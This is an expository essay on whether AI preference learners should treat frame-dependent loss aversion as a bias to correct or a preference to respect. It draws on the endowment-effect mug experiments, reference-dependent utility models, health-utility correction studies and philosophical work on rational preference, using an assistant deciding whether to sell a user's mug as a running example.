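# Whether preference learners should correct or respect loss aversion that depends on the frame

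## What changes when a good is kept rather than traded

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on the reference point, the state a person compares it with. Suppose one person starts the day with nothing and finds $20, while another starts with $40 and loses $20. Both end the day with $20, but only the second has lost anything.

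In the best-known case, people often demand far more money to give up an object they own than they would pay to get it, and the size of the gap seems to depend on why they hold the object. People hold a kept good to use or have it, like the coffee mug on a desk, and a traded good to exchange it, like the mugs on a shopkeeper's shelf or the money a shopper has set aside for spending. Owners seem to count giving up a kept good as a loss and giving up a traded good as an ordinary cost. The owner's purpose is then a frame, a feature of the situation that changes choices although the options stay the same.

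Frames create a problem for anyone who acts on another person's behalf, including value learners. A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from choices, statements or other evidence and acts on the result. If it sees a person put two prices on the same object, it has to decide whether the higher price reflects an error or something the person cares about. Economists and philosophers were debating this question long before it arose for AI systems.

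### Losses, gains and two prices

The simplest formula for loss aversion gives a change of x dollars, measured from the reference point, the value

v(x) = x for a gain, and v(x) = λx for a loss, with λ greater than 1.

If λ is 2, losing $10 weighs as much as gaining $20. *Exploring the Nature of Loss Aversion* (2006) calls 2 the "much cited value" and considers whether the figure instead varies with the person or with the thing at stake. It does vary between people. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* cites a review of eight experimental studies in which, on average, 22 percent of subjects weighted gains more than losses. The formula also leaves out some curvature, since Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observed that the step from losing $100 to losing $200 seems larger than the step from losing $1,100 to losing $1,200. This omission matters little for an object as cheap as a mug.

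Suppose a mug's intrinsic utility, its value apart from any comparison with a reference point, is worth m dollars to its owner. If she treats giving it up as a loss, she weights that loss by λ, so her selling price, the least she would accept, is λm. A person who owns no mug and can choose either a mug or cash is comparing two gains, so she asks only m. The buying price, the most a person would pay, is m if the buyer treats spending as an ordinary cost and m/λ if she treats it as a loss. If m is $5 and λ is 2, the owner asks $10 and the buyer offers either $5 or $2.50.

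Standard economic theory predicts almost no gap between what people would pay for a cheap good and what they would accept to give it up, since owning a mug barely changes a person's wealth. Thaler named the gap the endowment effect in 1980.

### The mug experiments

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested whether the gap survives in a real market. Their first experiment used 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell University, who began by trading tokens. The tokens were worthless except that the experimenters had promised to redeem each one for a fixed sum, which differed from student to student. Half the students owned a token and half could buy one, and each marked on a form the prices at which they would trade. The experimenters then found the price at which supply met demand.

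Next, they gave every other student a Cornell mug that sold for $6 at the bookstore and ran four more markets under the same rules. One of the four, drawn at random, would count for real. Because chance alone had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs should have gone to students who valued them more than their first owners did, for a total of 11 trades.

Token trading matched the theory. Median buying and selling prices were identical, and the three markets produced 12, 11 and 10 trades where the experimenters expected 11 each time. The four mug markets fell short of the prediction, with 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner asked $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 and then $2.25. Pens showed a similar gap. Across the first four experiments, token markets reached 91 percent of the predicted volume and markets in ordinary goods reached 31 percent.

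Some early readers suspected that students were bluffing to move the market price. Kahneman and colleagues therefore ran a fifth experiment in which a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by misstating a value. The gap remained. Their sixth and seventh experiments added a group of "choosers", who were not given a mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price.

| Experiment | Sellers (median) | Choosers (median) | Buyers (median) | Trades, actual and expected |
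|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first mug market | $5.25 | – | $2.75 | 4 of 11 |
| 5, random price | $5.75 | – | $2.25 | 6 of 14.5 |
| 6 | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 of 12.5 |
| 7, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 of 19 |

The paper's cleanest comparison is between sellers and choosers, because both go home with either a mug or money and neither spends anything. Sellers still asked for about twice as much as choosers, which is what the formula gives when λ is about 2. The effect also appeared without money in an earlier experiment by Knetsch. When students could choose freely between a mug and a chocolate bar, 56 percent took the mug. Among students who already had the mug, 89 percent kept it, while only 10 percent of students who already had the chocolate gave it up for the mug.

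Kahneman and colleagues give two explanations for why tokens show no gap. One is that nobody feels a loss in swapping a $5 bill for $6, because the two cancel. The other is that there is no general reason to expect people who hold goods for resale to be reluctant to sell them. The token markets cannot separate these explanations, because a token is held for exchange and also has an exact cash value. A shopkeeper's mug is held for exchange but has no exact cash value.

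The price gap is much better established than its cause, and researchers still dispute whether loss aversion produces it. A later paper, *The Endowment Effect*, added a third group, who received an object and stated what they would pay to keep it. Under the formula, they should offer λ times as much as a buyer, however they code the money. The comparison found no evidence of loss aversion and supported a rival explanation, that people price strategically when they buy and sell. The token markets are evidence against a crude version of that explanation, because the same students did not bluff over tokens under the same rules, but they may still bluff over goods whose value is unclear.

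Kahneman and colleagues concluded that loss aversion is a fundamental characteristic of preferences, not a mistake that experience would remove. Later work on experienced traders complicates the claim about experience. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a handbook survey of the field, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) use "preferences" for models of what people do rather than what they would like to do. The mug experiments do show a preference in that sense, but they leave open whether an assistant ought to honor it.

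### Goods given up "as intended"

Novemsky and Kahneman (2005), in *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion*, generalized the remark about resale, proposing that people show no loss aversion for exchange goods they give up "as intended". Their main example is money. A shopper who pays for shoes with money meant for shopping does not feel the payment as a loss, because the money has served its purpose. Sun and Mellers (2016), in *Trade-upgrade framing effects*, illustrate the idea with a shoe merchant who feels no loss when he sells his shoes.

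Novemsky and Kahneman described the support from their experiments as preliminary. The marketing scholars Ariely, Huber and Wertenbroch (2005) gave the fullest assessment at the time in *When Do Losses Loom Larger Than Gains?* By their summary, people on average demanded twice as much to give up a good as they would pay to acquire it. Buyers valued an item the same as people who chose between it and cash, as one would expect if spending is not a loss. When the studies used gambles in which people might give up money and get nothing for it, people were more cautious about the money, though this effect was less reliable.

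Ariely and colleagues welcomed the proposal but urged caution on several points. The gambles were unfamiliar, and people might answer differently after practice. The studies also elicited values with a random-price procedure, which is supposed to reveal what a good is worth to someone. In another study, changing only the range of prices in the draw moved the average value people put on a mug from $3.33 to $8.47.

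A more important gap in the evidence here is that researchers had seldom studied owners who were already inclined to sell. They had usually given people an object and immediately asked them to part with it. In the one exception that Ariely and colleagues cite, by Simonson and Drolet, people who had decided to sell based their asking price mainly on the market price. A willing seller's low asking price for a mug may therefore reflect the market price of mugs and reveal little about how much she values her own.

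Even the claim about money is disputed, partly because of an experiment that Kahneman helped to run. *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers with conflicting hypotheses design a test together. The results were broadly consistent with the view that people do perceive money outlays as losses, though according to an earlier version of the paper they did not decisively settle the dispute. The 1990 data are also mixed, since buyers offered nearly as much as choosers in the sixth experiment but a good deal less in the seventh.

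The boundary between use and exchange is plausible and fits the token markets and everyday commerce, but the direct evidence is mostly about money, and even that evidence is mixed. We can't be confident that the boundary falls exactly there, and a single word may be enough to move it. Sun and Mellers asked 232 people to imagine swapping a three-month gym card for a six-month one by working some hours at the gym. People whose instructions called the swap an "upgrade" offered 30.1 hours on average. Those told it was a "trade" offered 23.2 and reported a stronger feeling of loss, though both groups would have ended up with the same card. In a second experiment, the difference vanished once both descriptions mentioned the leisure time people would give up.

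### Planned trades and surprise losses

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) predicts a similar pattern from a different assumption. It takes the reference point to be what a person recently expected to have, whereas earlier work had mostly used the status quo, or what she already has. An employee who expected $60,000 and gets $50,000 has therefore suffered a loss, even if $50,000 is more than she has ever earned. Students who have just received a mug presumably expect to keep it, so selling it is a loss to them, while a merchant expects to sell his stock and does not lose anything he was counting on.

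In their model, a person's total utility is her intrinsic utility plus gain-loss utility, which comes from comparing the outcome with the reference point separately for each good. A gain worth d adds ηd and a loss worth d subtracts ηλd, where η (eta) is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to intrinsic utility.

Because expectations set the reference point, planning to buy something can make a shopper willing to pay more for it. Suppose a pair of shoes has an intrinsic value of 1 to her, gains and losses relative to her expectations have weight η, and losses count λ times as much as gains. If she expected to buy at price p, buying gives her 1 − p, with no felt gain or loss. Going home without the shoes gives her a felt gain of ηp from the money she keeps and a felt loss of ηλ from the shoes she misses, so she buys at any price up to (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). If she expected not to buy, she feels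 the payment as a loss and the shoes as a gain, so she buys only at prices up to (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ). Between those two prices, she will carry out whichever plan she made. If η is 1, λ is 3 and the shoes are worth $50 to her, that range is $25 to $100.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a buyer who knows the price in advance and can choose her plan picks the one that leaves her best off. She then buys exactly when the price is below the good's intrinsic value, and loss aversion changes neither her behavior nor her welfare. Loss aversion matters again when prices are uncertain or an offer comes as a surprise.

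In their model, Kőszegi and Rabin predict the pattern that Novemsky and Kahneman proposed, but they interpret it more narrowly, as a limit on the endowment effect and not on loss aversion itself. The merchant who feels no loss when he sells a good does feel a loss of money when an expected sale falls through. The model is difficult to test. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* estimates that an experiment would need about ten times as many subjects as researchers have typically used to detect the model's average effects reliably.

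### Ana's mug

Ana owns a mug whose intrinsic value to her is $5, and her loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2. She will sell the mug for $5 or more if she holds it for trade, but she asks $10 if she means to keep it. Her AI assistant, which can sell things for her, receives an offer of $7 for the mug.

The example assumes that the mug is equally useful to Ana in both cases and has no sentimental value, and that her $5 is her own valuation rather than a guess at the market price. It also assumes that she cannot buy an identical mug nearby for less than $7, since an owner who could would have little reason to refuse. Without these conditions, her two prices might differ for reasons that nobody disputes. The example is also simpler than the evidence, because Ana would name both prices, while in the mug experiments different people named the high and the low ones.

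If Ana holds the mug for trade, the $7 offer leaves her $2 ahead. If she meant to keep it, the loss of the $5 mug counts double, so the offer leaves her $3 behind (7 − (2 × 5) = −3). Yet in both cases she ends up with either a mug or $7.

Kőszegi and Rabin's model can reproduce Ana's prices with η at 1 and λ at 3 (their λ has to be larger because it multiplies only the gain-loss part). Suppose Ana expected to keep the mug and the offer surprises her. Keeping it gives her 5. Selling gives her 7 in intrinsic utility and another 7 for the unexpected money, minus 15 for losing the mug she expected to keep, for a total of −1. She refuses, and would refuse anything under $10. If she had known about the offer in advance and planned to accept it, selling would give her 7 with no loss. On intrinsic utility alone, selling is better in both cases, 7 to 5. The cases differ only in gain-loss utility,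 and whether that belongs in Ana's welfare or only in a forecast of what she will do is a separate question.

Suppose Ana meant to keep the mug. Should the assistant sell it for $7? If the extra weight she puts on the loss is a bias, it distorts her judgment of what the mug is worth to her, and the assistant should remove it and sell. If the extra weight is a preference, it is part of what she cares about, and the assistant should decline. A third answer is that neither frame takes priority over the other, so Ana's choices alone do not determine how the assistant should respond to any offer between $5 and $10.

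## The case for treating the extra weight on losses as a bias

### The same options should get the same ranking

Invariance is the principle that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on how they are presented. Ana's options are a mug and $7, and her reason for holding the mug doesn't change either one. So if the $7 is better for her when she holds the mug to trade, it is also better when she holds the mug to keep.

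The principle is most persuasive when two descriptions plainly match. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) retell Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programs, described by how many people would die, and 78 percent chose the gamble. It is hard to see how both majorities could be right, since each program leaves the same people alive under either description.

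Even some critics of the bias view accept part of this argument for mugs. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss the mug sellers who asked $7.12 and the choosers who asked $3.12. They think it would be very difficult to argue that being given a mug, rather than offered one, is a good reason to value it twice as much. But they add that we still can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

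*Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) describes a person's choices with a function U(x, f), called decision utility, where x is the item she ends up with and f is the frame. Her welfare is V(x), which leaves out the frame on the assumption that she does not care about it for its own sake. A frame biases her when U ranks the items differently from V. Measured in dollars, Ana's mug has a decision utility of 10 in the keeping frame and 5 in the trading frame, but V gives it only one value. If that value is below $7, the keeping frame misleads her about the offer, and if it is above $7, the trading frame does. Invariance therefore shows that there is an error somewhere, but showing that the error is in the keeping frame takes a further argument.

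In the formula for loss aversion, λ multiplies only losses, so it doesn't change how Ana ranks the mug and the money when both are gains or both are losses. If she has neither and may pick one, she compares a gain of 5 with a gain of 7 and takes the money. If she has both and must hand one over for nothing, she compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 14 and gives up the mug. Either way she ends up with the $7. She prefers the mug only when she counts it as a loss and the money as a gain, so a defender of correction can say that the $10 price comes from measuring the two things on different scales. Some critics of correction reject this argument's assumption that the mug's intrinsic utility stays at $5 while the frame changes. Others say that giving up a mug Ana meant to keep is a different outcome from trading a mug away, in which case her two rankings never conflicted.

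### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for debates about human enhancement, where many people think that raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good. They suspected that this view was partly due to status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Loss aversion is one source of this bias, because most changes bring both gains and losses, and a person who gives losses extra weight will tend to leave things as they are.

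The Reversal Test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall. She is asked whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she thinks so, she has to explain why the present value can't be improved. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, because few of a parameter's possible values are local optima, meaning points from which a small move either way makes things worse, and it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

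Bostrom and Ord cite a study of electricity customers in California that is close to a natural version of the test. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent kept their service and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 percent kept their service and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service that the first group had. Some customers may have had a good reason to stay, such as having already bought equipment to suit their service.

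The test reveals little when applied literally to Ana. She would refuse to sell her mug for $7 or to buy a second one at that price, but she can easily explain both refusals by saying that she needs only one mug.

The extended version, the Double Reversal Test, is more useful here. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence and that a permanent enhancement would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the enhancement. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent the rise. But someone who is happy to let intelligence rise then seems to have no reason to oppose the same rise today.

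Suppose, similarly, that a courier loses Ana's mug and pays her $7 in compensation, a deal she would have refused beforehand. A month later the courier finds the mug and offers to exchange it for the $7. Ana is now used to being without the mug, so getting it back would be a gain worth $5 to her, and she keeps the money. Neither the mug nor the money has changed. If she treats the $7 as ordinary spending money, loss aversion plays no part in this decision, which is a reason to trust it more than the one she would have made beforehand.

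There are several ways to meet the test, and transition costs matter most for Ana. Bostrom and Ord's example is the metric system, which few people doubt is better but which might still cost the United States too much to adopt. If parting with the mug would upset Ana, that upset is a transition cost, and it would justify refusing the offer only if avoiding it were worth more than $2 to her. Whether such a feeling counts toward her welfare, and whether she would predict its size correctly, are separate questions.

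Bostrom and Ord suggest that students who refuse to swap a mug for a chocolate bar, or the reverse, may have grown attached to the gift they received, and that this attachment "may be neither inappropriate nor in any sense irrational". Their main concern is ethical judgment, where a person is supposed to look beyond what she herself likes, although they say the test also applies to personal decisions. In Ana's case, then, the test gives grounds for suspecting a bias but does not establish one.

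### Missed gains and the exploitation argument

Loss aversion also makes people refuse trades that would benefit them. Suppose Ana owns four objects, each worth $5 to her, and receives offers of $6, $7, $8 and $9 for them. If she means to keep them all, she refuses every offer and forgoes a total gain of $10. If she also treats spending as a loss, she will pay at most $2.50 for another such object, so she turns it down at $4 even though it is worth $5 to her.

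The same thing happens with gambles. Gächter and colleagues (2021) offered people lotteries with an even chance of winning €6 or losing a set amount, which ranged from €2 to €7 across the lotteries. They classed 71 percent of their subjects as loss averse because they rejected lotteries in which the possible loss was smaller than the possible gain. Someone who turns down the lottery with a €5 loss, for example, gives up an average gain of €0.50.

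A more serious objection to inconsistent preferences is that other people can exploit them. The standard example is a person who will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. A trader can repeat these swaps until her money runs out. If Ana's two prices left her open to this, it would be hard to argue that they reflect what she cares about.

A trader cannot make money from Ana by repeatedly buying her mug and selling it back to her. If she means to keep the mug, he has to pay her at least $10 for it, and she will pay at most $5 to buy it back. Each round therefore leaves her with the mug and at least $5 of his money. He could profit only if her buying price were above her selling price. Her buying price is lower, which makes her trade too little.

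He also can't profit by changing the frame. Suppose he persuades Ana to think of the mug as something to trade, and buys it for $5. She will still pay no more than $5 to get it back, so at best he breaks even.

The only way to really exploit Ana is through her expectations. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with η = 1 and λ = 3 (the values that reproduce her prices), she will pay up to $10 for the mug if she expected to buy it. If she expected to sell it, she will accept as little as $2.50, because backing out would mean losing money she expected to have.

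| Ana's situation | She sells for at least | She buys for at most | Result of one round at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to keep the mug, treats spending as an ordinary cost | $10 | $5 | Ana gains $5 |
| Means to keep the mug, treats spending as a loss | $10 | $2.50 | Ana gains $7.50 |
| Holds the mug for trade, treats spending as an ordinary cost | $5 | $5 | Nobody gains |
| Expected to make each trade at the price offered | $2.50 | $10 | Ana loses $7.50 |

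A trader who controlled what Ana expected could therefore take $7.50 from her in each round. But if Ana knew both prices in advance and could choose her own plan, she would not plan to sell for $2.50 and buy back for $10. The danger comes from letting someone else set her expectations, so it is no reason for an assistant to override her when she turns down $7.

This leaves the argument from missed gains, which is weaker than it looks. Ana's refusal costs her $2 only if the mug is really worth $5 to her. If it is worth $10, the refusal saves her $3. We can use the missed trades to estimate how much the bias would cost, but we need other evidence that it is a bias.

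### How correction works

If the extra weight on losses is a bias, an adviser can try to measure it and remove it. The best-known proposal for doing this is in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). Infante and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but some of the answers are inconsistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer that the doctor discuss the inconsistencies with the patient. When that is impossible, they recommend correcting the answers with two theories. Prospect theory, which includes loss aversion and the tendency to misjudge probabilities, describes how the patient answered. Expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability and gives losses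 no extra weight, describes how the doctor should decide. The doctor fits prospect theory to the survey answers, sets its bias parameters to neutral values, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

The extra weight on losses affects the values estimated by a common survey method called probability equivalence, or the standard gamble. The method asks what risk of immediate death a person would accept for a cure. Suppose someone with back pain would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, expected utility theory then puts the value of life with back pain at 0.9.

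A loss-averse person may compare both results of the gamble with her present state. Death is then a loss and gets extra weight, so she accepts less risk than she otherwise would. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give a formula for this case. Leaving out their adjustment for misjudged probabilities, the corrected value is

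U = p / (p + λ(1 − p)),

where p is the chance of a cure at which she is indifferent. With p at 0.9 and λ at 2.25, a figure from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 work, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

The assistant divides Ana's $10 asking price for the mug by her λ of 2 and gets $5. So it sells the mug for $7, and by this measure she gains $2.

The result is sensitive to λ. If the assistant knew only that Ana asks $10, it should sell for $7 only if her λ were above 10/7, or about 1.43. Gächter and colleagues found a median of 1.33 in their lotteries and concluded that 2.25 is probably too high. At 1.33, the mug would be worth $7.52 to Ana, and selling it would cost her 52 cents. The lottery figure may not apply to mugs, but it shows how easily a standard correction could go too far. Some people don't overweight losses at all. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman and colleagues offered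 a choice between nothing and an even-odds lottery that loses money on average. More than half of respondents took the lottery, contrary to what experts had predicted. An assistant would therefore need to estimate λ for each person.

### Does correction recover what people value?

The main evidence for correction is that it can make conflicting measurements agree. The standard gamble usually gives higher values than certainty equivalence, a method in which people name a sure outcome that they find as good as a given gamble. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the 2001 correction removed this discrepancy. In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) similarly compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be in full health. The two methods gave significantly different values for three health states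 before correction, and the differences disappeared afterwards. We would expect this if each person has a single underlying value that the two methods distort differently.

But the values may have agreed only because correction pushes all values toward the middle of the scale, where they would agree whatever people's preferences were. A companion paper, *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), acknowledges this possibility. It discusses a health state with moderate problems in walking and slight problems in other activities. The time trade-off valued this state at 0.605 and the standard gamble at 0.706, and after correction both values were close to 0.45. The change would also have large effects on health policy. For a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and restores these patients to full health, the cost of each additional year of healthy life would fall from about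 €51,000 (time trade-off) or €68,000 (standard gamble) to about €36,000.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, tested this more directly by showing people both values. They used the time trade-off to measure how 66 German university students valued three health states, estimated each student's loss aversion, and asked which value fitted the student's preferences better. They then let the students set their own value on a sliding scale.

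| Health state | Uncorrected | Corrected | Students' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.809 | 0.587 | 0.797 |
| Moderate | 0.733 | 0.481 | 0.631 |
| Severe | 0.459 | 0.249 | 0.380 |

Most students preferred the uncorrected values, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mild state. Their own ratings moved toward the corrected values, but at most about 40 percent of the way. The study is small, and some students seemed confused by the questions. The correction also assumes that people take a longer life in poor health as their reference point and see the years they give up as a loss. Even so, the pattern suggests that the uncorrected values were somewhat too high and that the correction overshot. If Ana resembled these students, the mug's real value to her would be between $5 and $10, and the assistant could not tell from the correction alone whether to accept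 $7.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection to the attempt to recover error-free preferences. They call it "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and argue that it treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent knows what the person really wants, and the shell causes all the mistakes.

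Infante and colleagues start from a promise that economists such as Sunstein and Thaler make, to leave people better off by their own judgment. To keep that promise, the economists must treat purified preferences as the person's own judgments, not as objective facts about what is good for her. These preferences must also be the same in every frame, or they couldn't help a planner choose a frame. Objective facts might be consistent by nature, but a person's judgments will be consistent only if some kind of reasoning makes them so. The economists therefore have to assume that everyone has access to such reasoning. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how this reasoning works, beyond saying that it is free of the errors psychologists have found.

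They illustrate the problem with an imaginary man, SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man named Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to choose cream cake if it is near the front of the counter. The cake's position could still influence SuperReasoner, because better reasoning would stop him from misjudging calories but would not tell him how much he ought to enjoy cake. Similarly, a perfectly informed Ana could know that the mug is equally useful in both frames and still mind giving it up more in one of them.

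They do accept correction in some cases. Energy companies sometimes sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. An assistant could also safely correct Ana if she refused $7 for a token that she could only redeem for $5, but a mug has no redemption value to check her price against.

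One answer to the objection is that correction doesn't need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that purification can rest on structural rationality. On this view, Ana's preferences conflict by an external standard, whatever goes on in her mind. This is a good answer to the psychological objection, but it doesn't establish that the assistant should sell, because Ana would be just as consistent if she always asked $5 as if she always asked $10.

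Hausman's position suggests another answer. As Infante and colleagues describe it, he thinks that satisfying preferences is not what makes a life go well, but that preferences are usually good evidence of what does. Known flaws in decision-making, such as status quo bias, make that evidence less reliable. In a later reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. If we treat Ana's $10 as evidence in this way, we can correct it as we would the reading of a faulty scale, without assuming that she has a perfect reasoner inside her. But to correct it, we need to know how far off the $10 is.

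### Which frame is accurate?

The hardest problem for correction is identifying a person's true preferences. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn of a circularity trap, in which economists define a biased choice as one that conflicts with true preferences and then infer true preferences from unbiased choices. A more detailed model doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide which part of it represents what the person really wants. Prospect theory can separate the $5 from the λ in Ana's price, but it can't show that only the $5 matters.

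Their example of a man ordering lunch a week ahead shows how hard the decision can be. He is more likely to choose a salad if he orders just after eating, and a sandwich if he orders when hungry. Hunger may distort his judgment, or it may focus his attention on what he will want. Likewise, intending to keep a mug could lead Ana to exaggerate its value, or it could make her think about the mornings when she will use it. As a trader, she might think only about its market price and overlook what it is worth to her. The trading frame would then be the misleading one, and an assistant that corrected her price downward would leave out part of the mug's real value.

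The mug experiments give some reason to doubt this. Choosers, unlike traders, were deciding whether to take home a mug to use, so they had good reason to think about using it, and they still asked only about half as much as owners. The owners had held their mugs for only a short time and could not have learned much about them. This suggests that the owners' higher price reflects the prospect of giving the mug up more than any use that choosers had overlooked. But owning something, even briefly, may make people notice its good points.

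Bernheim and Taubinsky avoid the circularity by asking whether a person correctly understands her options and their consequences, which usually takes evidence beyond her choices. If Ana refuses the $7 because she wrongly believes she could never replace the mug, she has made a mistake that the assistant can point out. If she understands her options and their consequences and still wants to keep the mug, the case for correction depends on the claim that her reluctance to part with it should not count.

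Lipman and colleagues propose a compromise for health policy that leaves this question open. They would remove loss aversion when measuring how good or bad a health state is, since the surveys are meant to measure only that. Policymakers could then decide openly whether to add a premium for preventing losses, much as they already decide how far to discount future benefits. Ana's assistant could do the same, recording that the mug is worth $5 to her and that she values not giving it up at another $5. The assistant would sell the mug for $7 only if it had a reason to leave out the second amount.

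## The case for treating the extra weight as a preference

Supporters of the preference view think the assistant should count the second $5, because Ana minds giving up a mug she meant to keep and the assistant works for her.

They can also deny that invariance applies to Ana, since the principle covers only cases where the options stay the same. Taking the $7 completes a planned sale if she holds the mug for trade, but if she means to keep it, she loses something she had made part of her life. If these are different outcomes, she can prefer the sale to keeping the mug, and keeping the mug to the loss, without contradicting herself.

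### When two outcomes are really different

Philosophers and economists often use this move to make sense of choices that look inconsistent. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for his host. He takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices seem circular until we count "taking the large apple and leaving the host the small one" as a separate outcome.

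The philosopher John Broome worried in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that splitting outcomes this way could excuse any set of choices. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice says staying home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, so it is not the same outcome as staying home when he could have gone to Rome. But if people may split outcomes whenever they like, no choices can break the rule against circular preferences.

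Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers a variant in which people may distinguish outcomes however they like, but must be indifferent between any two whose difference gives no reason for a preference. Both versions have the same implication for Ana.

Broome (1993) turned this into an argument against followers of David Hume in *Can a Humean be moderate?* Humeans think that no preference is irrational on its own, and moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that moderate Humeans can't accept his remedy, because it means calling some individual preferences irrational. Without the remedy, he argues, their ban on irrational combinations rules out nothing. An assistant that accepts Ana's preferences as they are has the same problem, because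 it can't tell whether her two prices conflict until somebody decides which differences are worth caring about.

The intention alone in "I meant to keep it" is probably not a difference of the right kind. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that intentions are not reasons, because otherwise people could give themselves reasons just by making up their minds. If Ana had no reason to keep the mug before she decided to keep it, her decision didn't give her one. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, observes that decisions do seem to affect what it is rational to do. Broome explains this as a requirement that a person's attitudes be consistent, which doesn't show that any of them is justified. Ana can meet that requirement by changing her mind when the $7 offer arrives, and the requirement gives her no reason to charge an extra $5 for doing so.

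But an intention to keep something often comes with feelings that do count. Owners who mean to keep a mug may grow attached to it and feel worse about losing it than a shopkeeper would. Few people would deny that it is rational to prefer $7 without regret to $7 with regret. So under Broome's rule, the two sales can be different outcomes if they differ in regret or attachment, and not merely in whether the seller meant to keep the mug. To justify Ana's full $10 price, the regret would have to be as bad for her as losing $5.

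### Are fine descriptions an excuse?

Broome's rule only partly answers the charge that fine enough descriptions make any behavior consistent, since people can still disagree about which differences matter. Schick (1999), in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value*, doubts that valuing things by gains and losses is irrational. He holds that people value outcomes as they see them, so a mug seen as a possession and a mug seen as a possible acquisition may have different values. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, objects that this would permit almost every framing effect. For instance, in the problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, "200 saved" and "400 dead" could count as different outcomes, and nobody who treated them differently would be making a mistake. Nebel concludes that we need a theory of what there is reason to want before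 we can decide which descriptions to accept.

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tried to do without such a theory by asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares about how staying home relates to that particular alternative. Maurice's preferences are rational if he does care, and irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that they go in a circle. We can ask Ana a similar question. If she asks more because she minds losing things she meant to keep, her two prices make sense together. If she never noticed that she would name two prices and can't see why she would, the finer description is just someone else's rationalization of her prices.

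A finer description also commits Ana to other choices. Suppose a friend gives her a mug, lets her get used to owning it and takes it back an hour later. By the formula for loss aversion, she gains 5 and then loses 10, which leaves her 5 worse off than if the friend had never come. If losing the mug is that bad, she should be willing to pay up to $5 to prevent the visit. If she foresees all this and would pay nothing, she cares less about the loss than her selling price suggests. So her other choices could count against the claim that she is dealing with different outcomes.

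### Can a preference for what one has be irrational?

Nebel also argues that most economists are not entitled to call Ana's preference irrational. He uses "status quo bias" to mean a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not this is a mistake. He distinguishes objective theories, on which the features of an outcome give people reasons to prefer it, from subjective theories, on which reasons depend on what people already want. Economists usually rely on a subjective theory, yet they tend to treat status quo bias as irrational.

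A subjectivist can set aside preferences that would not survive full information and clear thinking. This deals with some cases, such as a worker who stays in a low-paying job partly because she doesn't know what else she could find. But economists have also found status quo bias in people who seem to have nothing relevant left to learn, and Ana already knows all about her mug. The subjectivist could stipulate that an ideal chooser ignores what she currently has, but Nebel replies that this assumes what the subjectivist needs to prove.

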